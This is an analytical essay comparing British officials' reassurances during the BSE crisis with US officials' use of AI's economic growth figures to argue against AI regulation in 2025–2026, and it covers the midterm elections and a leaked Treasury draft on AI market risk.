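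The Southwood working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans from BSE appeared remote. It relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for at least two centuries without known harm, and BSE seemed likely to have come from scrapie. The working party added that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong. Ministers and officials often quoted the reassuring judgment over the next few years but seldom mentioned the warning.

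The working party advised manufacturers to keep brains and certain other organs out of baby food, but it did not explain why older children and adults could safely eat them. This mattered because cattle usually carry BSE for about five years before they show symptoms, so farmers sent most infected animals to slaughter while they still looked healthy. Southwood later said that his group had considered a wider ban but did not expect MAFF to accept one. If he remembered correctly, the ministry's interests influenced independent scientists without anyone pressuring them.

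The government then went further than its advisers. In June 1989 it announced a ban on using the brain, spinal cord and several other organs of cattle in human food, which took effect in England and Wales that November. A ministry that cared only about farmers might have limited the ban to baby food, since scientific advice supported that. But the organs were worth little compared with the meat, so the wider ban cost the industry little and helped to protect the reputation of beef.

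### What officials said in 1990

In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat in Bristol had died of a spongiform encephalopathy. No cat was known to have caught scrapie, so the case suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. Many schools stopped serving beef, and France, West Germany and Italy briefly blocked imports of British beef. Officials had good reason to fear a strong reaction to bad news.

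Sir Donald Acheson, the government's Chief Medical Officer, responded by saying that everyone could eat British beef safely. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. The public inquiry later criticised Acheson, saying in a passage quoted by the Telegraph that he "was in no position to allay" the concern raised by the cat and avoided it by talking only about beef. He did not explain that he considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infective.

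Only the organ ban gave Acheson grounds for saying that beef was safe, and that depended on workers removing the dangerous organs from every carcass. He left out this condition, so people who heard him could easily conclude that BSE was harmless to them. Acheson worked for the Department of Health, which had no duty to promote farming, so MAFF's divided role cannot fully explain the false reassurance.

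The government also repeated that there was "no evidence that BSE can be transmitted to humans", as the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* recounts. This was true but meant little in 1990, because diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to appear in people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that BSE infects humans, and that if it does, there is a 5 per cent chance of a recognised human case by 1990. When no case appears, the official's estimate should fall to

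(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 9.5 per cent.

Waiting several years without seeing a human case would therefore have told the official almost nothing.

### How the safeguards weakened

The government took precautions against a human risk that most of its officials thought remote. They had serious gaps.

| Precaution | Start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on feeding cattle protein to cattle | July 1988 | Feed mills still used the protein for pigs and poultry, and traces got into cattle feed |
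| Slaughter of cattle with symptoms | August 1988 | Most infected cattle looked healthy; farmers at first received only half the value of a confirmed case |
| Ban on brain, spinal cord and other organs in food | November 1989 | Some slaughterhouses left pieces of spinal cord on carcasses |
| Surveillance of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar human illness | May 1990 | It could find victims only years after they were infected |

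The organ ban depended on slaughterhouse workers cutting out the spinal cord by hand, quickly and many times a day. When government vets made unannounced visits in 1995, they found failings in how nearly half of the slaughterhouses handled the banned organs. Some factories also used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from backbones, and any cord still attached could end up in burgers and pies. The government did not ban that practice for cattle until December 1995.

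The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) links this laxity to official beliefs. It finds that many people's conviction that BSE did not threaten human life affected how rigorously the government carried out its safeguards. The government told neither the public nor the people carrying out and enforcing the rules that BSE might infect humans. A worker who left some spinal cord on a carcass could reasonably think he was breaking a minor hygiene rule.

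Small lapses can matter a great deal when a safeguard is meant to be nearly complete. If workers properly clean 98 of every 100 infected carcasses, two carry dangerous tissue into food. If they properly clean only 90, ten do, so a fall in compliance of about 8 per cent makes people's exposure five times as high.

The lapses had other causes besides reassurance. More than 40,000 cattle born after the feed ban developed BSE, partly because officials did not realise how little contaminated feed could infect a cow. The inquiry also criticises slow bureaucracy and officials who gave too little thought to how policies would be carried out. Still, the organ ban did a lot of good, because without it people would have eaten much more of the most infectious tissue from cattle slaughtered after it began. Epidemiologists led by Roy Anderson estimated in 1996 that about 450,000 infected cattle had entered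 the food supply before the ban and about 280,000 between then and the end of 1995.

### The announcement and its cost

CJD mostly affects people in their sixties. In 1995 and early 1996 the surveillance unit in Edinburgh found it in a group of much younger patients, whose brains showed an unfamiliar pattern of damage. Late in 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that he later called the statement a mistake, though he said the scientific advice behind the government's position was given in good faith.

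On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament about ten cases of a new variant of the disease (vCJD) and said the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the organ ban. The inquiry concluded that the government had established the probable link as early as it reasonably could. *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000) attributes the long wait for the announcement to scientists' considerable difficulty in understanding the disease.

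Within a week of the announcement, the European Union banned exports of British beef worldwide, and the ban lasted more than three years. To restore confidence, the government barred cattle older than thirty months from the food supply and paid farmers to have millions of them slaughtered. By October 2000 the crisis had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion, according to The Telegraph, or about ten times the annual value of beef exports before the announcement. vCJD has killed 178 people in Britain, many of them in their teens or twenties. Deaths peaked in 2000 and then fell, although scientists had feared a far larger epidemic.

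These costs make it hard to see the government's conduct as a clever defence of the beef industry. Strict enforcement in slaughterhouses and feed mills from 1989 would have cost a small fraction of £5 billion. Much of the human exposure had already happened by then, so it would not have prevented all the deaths or the loss of exports. But it would have shortened the epidemic in cattle, and franker statements would have made the announcement less of a shock.

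### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

A new Labour government announced a public inquiry in December 1997 and appointed Lord Phillips, a senior judge, to lead it with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist. Their terms of reference, reproduced on the BSE Inquiry's archived website, required them to judge the government's response by "the state of knowledge at the time". This gave them some protection against hindsight. They were also investigating ministers of the defeated Conservative party, so they had no obvious political reason to be lenient.

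The inquiry was fairly lenient. It found that most of those responsible for the response to BSE deserved credit, that the government had taken sensible measures and had not lied about BSE, and that MAFF had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. Officials tried to prevent an "alarmist over-reaction" because they believed the risk was remote. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance that followed a mistake, and described the officials' approach as one "whose object was sedation".

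The inquiry could reach both conclusions because officials had misled people while largely believing what they said. The Independent quotes the inquiry's explanation: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Many of them also saw enough of a risk to ban the organs, but they didn't believe in the danger strongly enough to make sure the ban worked.

If the BSE Inquiry was right, officials misjudged the risk more because of an honest scientific error than because of beef's economic importance. Independent scientists made the same error, as did doctors in a department with no responsibility for farmers, and the comparison with scrapie gave them a good reason for it. However, evidence against that comparison grew after 1990, and officials did not become correspondingly less confident. The inquiry says that the government did not hide this evidence from the public, but did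 not tell people about any change in how likely it thought human infection was. The error lasted until people began to die, so motivated belief may have contributed to it.

The finding that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers also does not rule out cultural capture in Kwak's sense, which is hard to prove. Without such a policy, its staff could still have thought about farmers every day and rarely met the parents of children who eat burgers. The inquiry attributed officials' fear of an over-reaction to their belief that the risk was remote, but an over-reaction would have harmed farmers most. Beef's importance may therefore have affected what officials said even if it never changed what they believed. Officials faced a version of the dilemma over whether to issue a warning that could itself cause losses, though they thought there was little to warn about.

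### Promoting and policing an industry

The government took away much of MAFF's responsibility for food safety without waiting for proof that the ministry had been biased. In April 2000, six months before the inquiry published its report, it opened the Food Standards Agency, an independent body with a duty to protect consumers. Just Food describes the agency as a response to the BSE crisis. The government abolished MAFF in 2001, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. Separating food safety from promoting the industry makes it easier for the public to trust a reassurance, because the people giving it have no duty to sell the product, but it would not have corrected the mistaken comparison of BSE with scrapie.

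Governments have similarly made the same departments responsible for AI safety and for promoting the industry. In 2025 the American Commerce Department housed both the federal centre that tests advanced AI models and a programme to promote exports of American AI. Britain's technology department was responsible for the AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, while also trying to attract data centres. The BSE case suggests that officials in such departments could sincerely tell the public that AI is under control, and that their assurances could make safeguards less effective even if no minister relaxed a rule. Testers, security staff and inspectors have to carry out tedious checks for a danger they may never have seen, and they are likely to be less careful if their own government tells them it is remote.

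No large group of cattle farmers campaigned to warn the public that beef might kill them, but the heads of several leading AI companies have described their own products as dangerous. Officials who reassure the public about AI therefore have to contradict part of the industry they are supposed to be protecting.

The inquiry wrote that "uncertainty can justify action" before anyone knows whether a new disease harms people, and that advisory committees should not water down their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming the public. According to the Health Foundation, it recommended taking reasonable precautions even when a risk to humans appears unlikely, and being open about the risk. The government had taken many such precautions against BSE by the end of 1989, but it had not told the slaughterhouse workers what the precautions were for.

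## The growth argument against regulating AI, 2025 to 2026

From November 2025, American officials defended AI by citing its share of the country's economic growth and warning that regulation would put that growth at risk. British ministers, by contrast, had defended beef by saying that it was safe. The growth argument does not depend on AI being safe, so an official can use it without taking any view on what AI systems might do. It also makes precaution look expensive however large the danger is. Most of the officials who used it were discussing whether AI would disappoint investors or destroy jobs, and they rarely mentioned the possibility of serious harm.

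### OpenAI's backstop remark

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, when the interviewer asked what she meant, she spoke of a "backstop", a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. Under such a guarantee the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and cover a larger share of the cost.

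Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a federal guarantee, lenders might provide $6 billion at 9 per cent, so the developer pays $540 million a year in interest and has to raise the other $4 billion. With the guarantee, they might provide $9 billion at 5 per cent, so the developer pays $450 million a year in interest and raises only $1 billion, but taxpayers could owe up to $9 billion if the project fails. The guarantee would turn the federal government's mostly indirect stake in AI into a direct one.

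Friar soon withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Dataconomy, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI and noted that the country had at least five major developers, which implied that it could manage without one of them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials who said the idea was not being considered.

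The government's refusal to consider the guarantee suggests that there were limits to what it would do to prolong the boom. But refusing was easy while private investors were still lending freely, and a rescue for OpenAI would have been unpopular. Some in Congress were not reassured, and a letter to Sacks that the Senate Banking Committee published raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately making the economy depend on it so that the government would have to step in. Leicht suspects the company of something similar, though he doubts that the rescue would ever come.

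The eight largest AI-related stocks had lost a combined $900 billion since the previous Friday, according to TipRanks' *Trump Dismisses AI Bubble Fears as Nasdaq 100 Sinks*, when a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried about an AI bubble. He replied, "No, I love AI." He was dismissing only market risk. His answer is also poor evidence of what he believed, since a president who feared a bubble would be unlikely to say so during a sell-off.

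### From "Growth Engine" to executive order

On 18 November Trump made the growth argument against state regulation of AI. He wrote that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" and asked Congress to replace state rules with a single federal standard, perhaps as part of a defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). In the same post he also warned of losing to China and attacked "Woke AI", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*.

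Sacks made the economic case more sharply six days later. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had supplied nearly half of American growth in the first half of the year. (Asianet Newsable misreported the figure as nearly half of GDP, an error much like the one in the CBS report.) He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards." Critics such as the Open Markets Institute took this as preparation for a bailout. The next day Sacks said he was puzzled by this reading, since he had already opposed a bailout and did not think one was needed.

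Sacks's denial is believable. He had ruled out a rescue less than three weeks earlier, and letting one company fail is compatible with fearing a slump in the whole industry. If he was not asking for public money, he most likely meant that government should avoid causing the reversal itself. He was therefore stressing a market risk that Trump had dismissed. The same fear could have led him to ask for closer supervision of the lenders who finance data centres, but he used it to argue that government should keep out of the way.

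Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The day before, Trump had spoken of "total dominance in technology" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase fits competition with China better than concern about a recession.

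In 2004 a federal bank regulator overrode state lending laws by issuing a rule. But Trump's order cancelled no state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel one. The administration kept trying to override state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict.

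xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, in EPIC's view, drops "many important safety and testing requirements". This looks like Georgia's retreat on predatory lending in 2003, though the lawsuits may have pushed Polis to do something he already wanted to do. He had doubts about state regulation before then, and by the summer of 2025 he was supporting a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

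The order and the lawsuit both affected safety risk because they threatened state rules on testing and disclosure, as well as rules on discrimination. Neither required anyone to deny that AI could be dangerous.

### "An interesting piece of science fiction"

The market's reaction to Citrini's scenario of mass unemployment among office workers, published in February 2026, was milder than the Open Markets Institute suggests. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell just over 1 per cent on the Monday and recovered the loss on the Tuesday, according to Niquette and Shirley (2026). Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told them that the Citrini paper was "an interesting piece of science fiction" that broke basic rules of economic accounting.

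Yared relied on an identity in the national accounts. Whatever an economy produces is income for somebody, and somebody buys it. He argued that if AI greatly increases production, income and spending must rise too, and if they do not, AI has failed to deliver on its promise. On this view, the productivity boom and the collapse in spending that Citrini described could not both happen.

The identity always holds, but it does not determine how much the economy produces. In an invented economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60 and spend 95 per cent of it, while owners of companies earn 40 and spend half. Households spend 57 + 20 = 77, and investment, government and exports account for the remaining 23. If AI raises the amount the economy can produce to 110, but cuts wages to 40 and raises owners' income to 70, household spending falls to 38 + 35 = 73. Other spending would then have to rise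 from 23 to 37 to buy everything companies could make. If it does not, companies cut production until output and spending balance at a lower level.

Citrini's scenario is therefore possible in principle. Its likelihood depends on how quickly wages fall and how much the owners invest, and the accounting does not determine either. Economies have absorbed many labour-saving inventions without a lasting shortage of spending, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had that record in mind when he said that more investment is normally followed by more employment. Yared had good reasons to doubt the scenario, but he overstated his case when he said it violated basic economics.

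He denied the risk of job loss and of the fall in share prices that Citrini thought would follow, but accepted that there would be "some volatility and some disruption". He also said he preferred research to "apocalyptic science fiction scenarios". That phrase could cover a loss of control over AI, but his interviewers were asking about employment. Earlier that day he had told a conference of business economists that the administration did not want "government overregulation" to prevent the buildout. He may have hoped to steady the market, but the index was already recovering when he spoke.

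### "Equivalent to halting the U.S. economy"

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. On 3 May he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", because AI had supplied 75 per cent of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, finds a basis for the number in official statistics, which show that investment in information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2 per cent. Soto and colleagues deduct imports, which this calculation does not, and put AI's share of growth at about a third.

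Even a correct figure for AI's share of growth would not support his conclusion, because if AI spending stopped growing, the output it already supports would remain. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports an estimate by Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics that cutting AI spending by 10 per cent a year would take around 0.1 percentage points off American growth. If the effect is proportional, halving that spending would take off around half a point. The loss would be larger if share prices also fell, but Furman puts the combined effect of the buildout and the rise in AI shares at only about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

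Sacks also moved from spending on data centres to "progress in AI", which is different. A moratorium on construction would cut the investment that appears in the growth figures. A law requiring developers to test a model before release, or to report accidents, might take some staff time and cause a few weeks' delay while construction continued. The growth argument is strong against a moratorium but weak against such a law, unless investors would react to even a mild safety law by investing elsewhere. Officials who used the argument seldom made this distinction.

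Sacks was a private investor again by May, so his post is not an official judgment, but he had made the same argument in office. According to Bove, the Wall Street Journal reported that near the end of his tenure Sacks told a meeting of technology leaders and lawmakers that slowing AI would do great damage to growth. He appears to have been as confident in a closed meeting as he was on X, although an adviser would also want to persuade industry leaders and legislators.

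### Which came first, the policy or the figures

The administration's policy predates the figures that officials later cited to support it. Shortly after taking office in January 2025, Trump scrapped Joe Biden's AI policy, which had set safety and transparency requirements for developers. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that restrictions would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Congress considered blocking most state AI laws before the end of the summer. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks led, had a section titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

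Furman published his 92 per cent figure on 27 September 2025, after all of this, so it cannot have caused a policy that already existed. In November, Trump revived an earlier proposal. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes Republicans that month as "again shopping" language against state enforcement.

Officials could see share prices rising from 2023 onwards, so the dependence theory does not require them to have had GDP statistics. But the Biden administration was adding safety requirements while share prices rose, and policy changed direction when the president changed in January 2025. This suggests that ideology drove the change. The growth figures then gave officials a new way to justify what they already wanted.

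The growth argument was not especially persuasive. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout this period, yet Congress passed no law to override state AI laws, and the administration had to rely on orders, lawsuits and proposals. The public record does not show that any lawmaker changed sides because of the growth figures.

The way officials handled the figures slightly favours motivated belief over an honest mistake. By January 2026 economists had published much lower estimates that accounted for imports, but in May Sacks was still using a method that ignored imports. An honest mistake should shrink as corrections arrive. However, an advocate who knows a number is inflated may also keep using it, and nothing in the record shows whether officials sincerely believed the figures.

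Competition with China is a less convincing motive than officials suggest in their speeches. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A government whose first concern was to stay ahead of China would more naturally have refused, though one can argue that such sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American suppliers. Nvidia's commercial interest is a simpler explanation for the decision.

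Trump intervened for Nvidia again in November 2026. Huang resigned during a personal scandal, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. Trump and Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and the board reinstated him eleven days after he left. Several Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had stepped in. Trump may plausibly have acted to protect the stock market or because of his close relationship with Huang.

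The closest thing to direct evidence of a financial motive comes from the Los Angeles Times article *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026). It reports that in September, while Trump was publicly dismissing warnings about AI, he privately expressed concern that public hysteria could jolt markets that had become too concentrated in AI shares. The article names no source for this. If the report is accurate, Trump was more willing to admit market risk in private than when a reporter asked him about a bubble. But "hysteria" suggests that he thought the warnings were wrong. If so, like the British officials who feared an over-reaction to BSE, he was not hiding a danger he believed in.

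### Exposed governments that regulated anyway

If dependence made governments complacent, the most exposed ones should regulate least. The table compares several governments' stakes with what they did.

| Government | Main stake in AI | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California | Income tax on AI shares | Passed AI safety laws in 2025 and 2026 |
| New York | Income tax on earnings in finance | Passed a law on the most advanced models |
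| Texas | About 27% of planned American data-centre capacity | Paused grid approvals for data centres |
| United States (federal) | Share prices and the spending they support | Tried to override state laws |
| European Union | Much less AI investment than the United States | Postponed its rules for high-risk systems |
| France, in 2023 | Hopes for one young developer, Mistral | Opposed EU rules that it had itself proposed |

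California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first of his state's laws on 29 September 2025, two days after Furman's post. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. When he signed it, AI share prices were rising, which adds to the state's budget. Illinois has also passed AI legislation.

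California's example has limits because its law does not stop a company from releasing a model or building a data centre, so it posed little threat to share prices or the state's receipts. The British ban on cattle organs in food was also easier to adopt because the organs were worth little. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 was more demanding and would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A financial stake may affect how strict a law is even when it does not prevent one.

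Party affiliation explains the American pattern at least as well as exposure does. Democrats govern California, Illinois and New York, and Trump's administration is Republican. Exceptions on both sides include Polis, a Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. Fiefia proposed a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it in 2026 but intends to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

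Texas's pause concerned risks to the electricity grid, and Texans complained mostly about power bills and water in a state prone to drought. A government can become much stricter about data centres without considering what the models inside them can do.

The European Union has far less AI wealth to lose, but it has also retreated from regulation. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU delayed most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Kraus dates the change of mood earlier. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act. The G7's 2023 code of conduct had dwelt on self-replicating models, but the statement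 on AI it issued in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety".

France changed its position even sooner. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, one of its co-founders and a former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The sum was far too small to matter to the French economy, so France must have been protecting AI wealth it hoped to gain rather than wealth it already had.

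Kraus attributes the wider shift to Trump's influence, competition between countries, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of commercial success. Several of these involve a fear of falling behind, which countries with little AI industry feel strongly. In this small group of governments, then, the size of a government's economic stake in AI does not predict whether it relaxed its rules. The prospect of growth predicts this somewhat better, though it can hardly explain why California regulated.

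### Data centres and the November 2026 elections

Officials who defended AI as a source of growth also had to persuade voters to live near data centres. In May 2026 a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community. Trump responded in August by writing that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. By October he no longer expected the promise of growth to be enough to persuade residents, and he suggested that companies pay them a "dividend".

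On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to their 44. They also gained six governorships. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won after promising a moratorium on new data centres. According to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026), the polling firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 local referendums on restricting data centres, and voters had approved 44 of the 45 that were fully counted.

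It is less clear how far AI decided the result. In the Associated Press's poll, about a quarter of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, well below the shares who said the same about corruption or the cost of living. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". The NBC poll's broader wording probably accounts for much of the difference.

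Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records as AI "boosters". This figure means little without the proportion of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so boosters would have lost more seats in any election that went badly for Republicans.

Political donations did not save the industry's position. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Anthropic, by contrast, gave at least $20 million to a group that backs stricter rules. Lobbying may still explain what the administration did before the election, since an industry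 can have access to officials without succeeding with voters.

The 2026 election results weaken one part of the dependence theory, which holds that officials protect the boom because they would lose elections in a slump. The governing party lost heavily while the boom was still going. In a CNBC survey shortly before the vote, only 34 per cent of Americans approved of Trump's handling of the economy. Richer households own most of the shares, while inflation, at 3.7 per cent, affected everyone. A politician who judges voters' mood by the stock market could therefore be badly misled.

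Share prices rose on the Wednesday after the midterm elections, and Trump claimed credit, although shares in companies that rent out AI computing power fell sharply. On the Thursday the S&P 500 dropped by 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq by 5.5 per cent, their worst day since April 2025. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) links the fall to fears that Democrats would slow construction, while the Associated Press stresses rising borrowing costs. Heather Long, an economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Scripps News (*What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash*) that the election had sped up a correction that was already coming.

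If households spend 2 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, a lasting 4.4 per cent fall in share prices would cut their spending by only about $35 billion, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. Trump presented the fall as a disaster and blamed voters for it, telling Americans that their retirement accounts had fallen because of the Democrats' victory and that "you only have yourselves to blame!"

By Friday 6 November the White House was making two incompatible arguments about data centres. Trump wrote that they were "GOLD" and that "only foolish leadership" would turn them away. The same day, his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, told reporters that the economy could thrive even if construction slowed, that growth did not depend on building every planned site, and that the president respected places that did not want data centres. Hassett also conceded that worries about an AI bubble deserved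 attention, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

Hassett's view is close to Furman's estimates and far from Sacks's claim that stopping AI would halt the economy. He had an obvious reason to say so then, since investors had panicked over that possibility. A large estimate of dependence had supported the argument against regulation in May 2026, while a small one helped calm the market in November. Officials who truly believed that the economy would stop without AI could not have changed their account so easily, which suggests that the growth figures influenced their public statements more than their beliefs.

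Opposition to data centres is only loosely connected to safety risk. Most of it concerns bills, water and tax breaks, and a governor who settles those complaints may have no other objection to AI. But the election also brought in politicians who want to regulate the models themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, called for a pause in AI development. Members of both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety.

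In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Sixteen days after the November election, Trahan published a new version that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The country was about as economically dependent on AI as it had been in June, but her party was about to control the House. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

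## The US Treasury in 2026: an unpublished market warning and action on a cyber threat

Some Treasury analysts thought a downturn in AI would hurt much of the financial system, according to a draft report for their superiors that leaked in July 2026. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was praising the AI industry for its spending. But after banks warned that advanced AI models could expose the systems they use to send money, he had spent the spring and early summer moving a government that disliked AI regulation towards reviewing new models.

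### What the analysts wrote

NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*, published on 6 July, describes the draft. Career civil servants wrote it for Bessent, other financial regulators and Kevin Warsh, who had recently succeeded Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve. They had finished it weeks earlier and were waiting for formal approval before it went to these readers. NOTUS expected it to be released to the public eventually.

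The analysts compared AI with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, when investors paid very high prices for internet companies that often had little revenue. Share prices collapsed from 2000, and a recession followed in 2001. They thought today's leading AI companies were financially stronger, since many are mature and profitable, with healthier balance sheets and more revenue to support their share prices.

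The analysts saw a likeness because the boom can continue only if investors keep paying for data centres and AI companies grow as fast as they have promised. Electricity shortages, broken supply chains or geopolitical tension could interrupt either. The analysts also noted that a few companies dominate the industry and that it relies heavily on private lenders and investors, whose dealings are harder for outsiders to follow than public markets.

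Their main worry was how far a downturn would spread, because AI companies are more deeply embedded in the economy than dotcom companies were. If a cloud company cancels a data centre, a chipmaker loses an order, a utility may have built a power station for a customer that never arrives, and the private credit fund that lent to the developer may not be repaid. One pension fund could have invested in all of them. Before 2008, the Federal Reserve's models left out this kind of chain of losses.

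They also found that fewer individual investors had bought into AI than into dotcom companies, so more of the losses would fall on large institutions. Many households would still be exposed, because they hold AI shares through those institutions.

The draft was milder about the speed of a downturn. The analysts expected less of an immediate crash than in the early 2000s, with companies cutting back, investors losing confidence and the economy growing more slowly. A profitable company can cut spending gradually. In a hypothetical example, an internet start-up in 2000 that loses $50 million a year and has $25 million left closes within six months if investors stop funding it. A cloud company that spends $100 billion a year on data centres might instead cut that spending by a quarter each year. After three years it spends about $42 billion, and its suppliers have lost more than half of their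 orders from it without a sudden collapse. A decline like that would give officials more time to respond, but they could also spend that time hoping it will reverse.

### The 1990s as a model and as a warning

Bessent used the same decade to make the opposite point. In New York on 25 June he praised the largest technology companies for investing $750 billion in AI that year, and asked whether AI could raise productivity by at least as much as the dotcom era had. Niquette and Shirley had already reported in February that he and other senior officials had hailed AI investment as a parallel to the 1990s boom in the internet and personal computers, which had supported strong growth and low unemployment while inflation stayed under control.

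Both uses of the comparison are accurate. The internet did make the economy more productive, and people who bought technology shares at the peak still lost most of their money. An official can therefore present the 1990s as a model and omit the losses without saying anything false. Bessent's speech was optimistic because it left out the dangers. The analysts' draft, which covered both the strengths and the dangers, shows that his department had that information.

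Another official, Kevin Hassett, conceded in early November that worries about a bubble deserved attention, but said on television later that month that the leading AI companies were "really printing money", unlike the dotcoms. Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble* compares this claim with Anthropic's share prospectus, which shows $6.6 billion of positive operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 but also an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion. A company can report both because customers may pay in advance and some costs, such as shares given to employees, use no cash. The Treasury analysts would have agreed with Hassett that these companies are sounder than the dotcoms, but they did not think this removed the danger the companies posed to the economy.

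When NOTUS asked about the draft, a Treasury spokesperson said it was unvetted and did not represent the department's policies or views. The official position was that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age". The spokesperson did not dispute any particular finding. Any draft awaiting approval is unvetted, so the reply is little help in judging whether the analysts were right.

NOTUS slightly overstates the case when it writes that administration officials had never voiced similar unease, since David Sacks had warned of a recession while still at the White House. But he used the economy's dependence on AI as a reason to leave the industry alone, whereas the analysts treated it as a risk regulators should know about.

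The government's stake may also become more direct. Trump has floated having the government buy shares in AI companies so that the public would benefit from their growth. The Treasury would then probably be assessing the risks of an industry in which the government was an investor.

### What became of the draft

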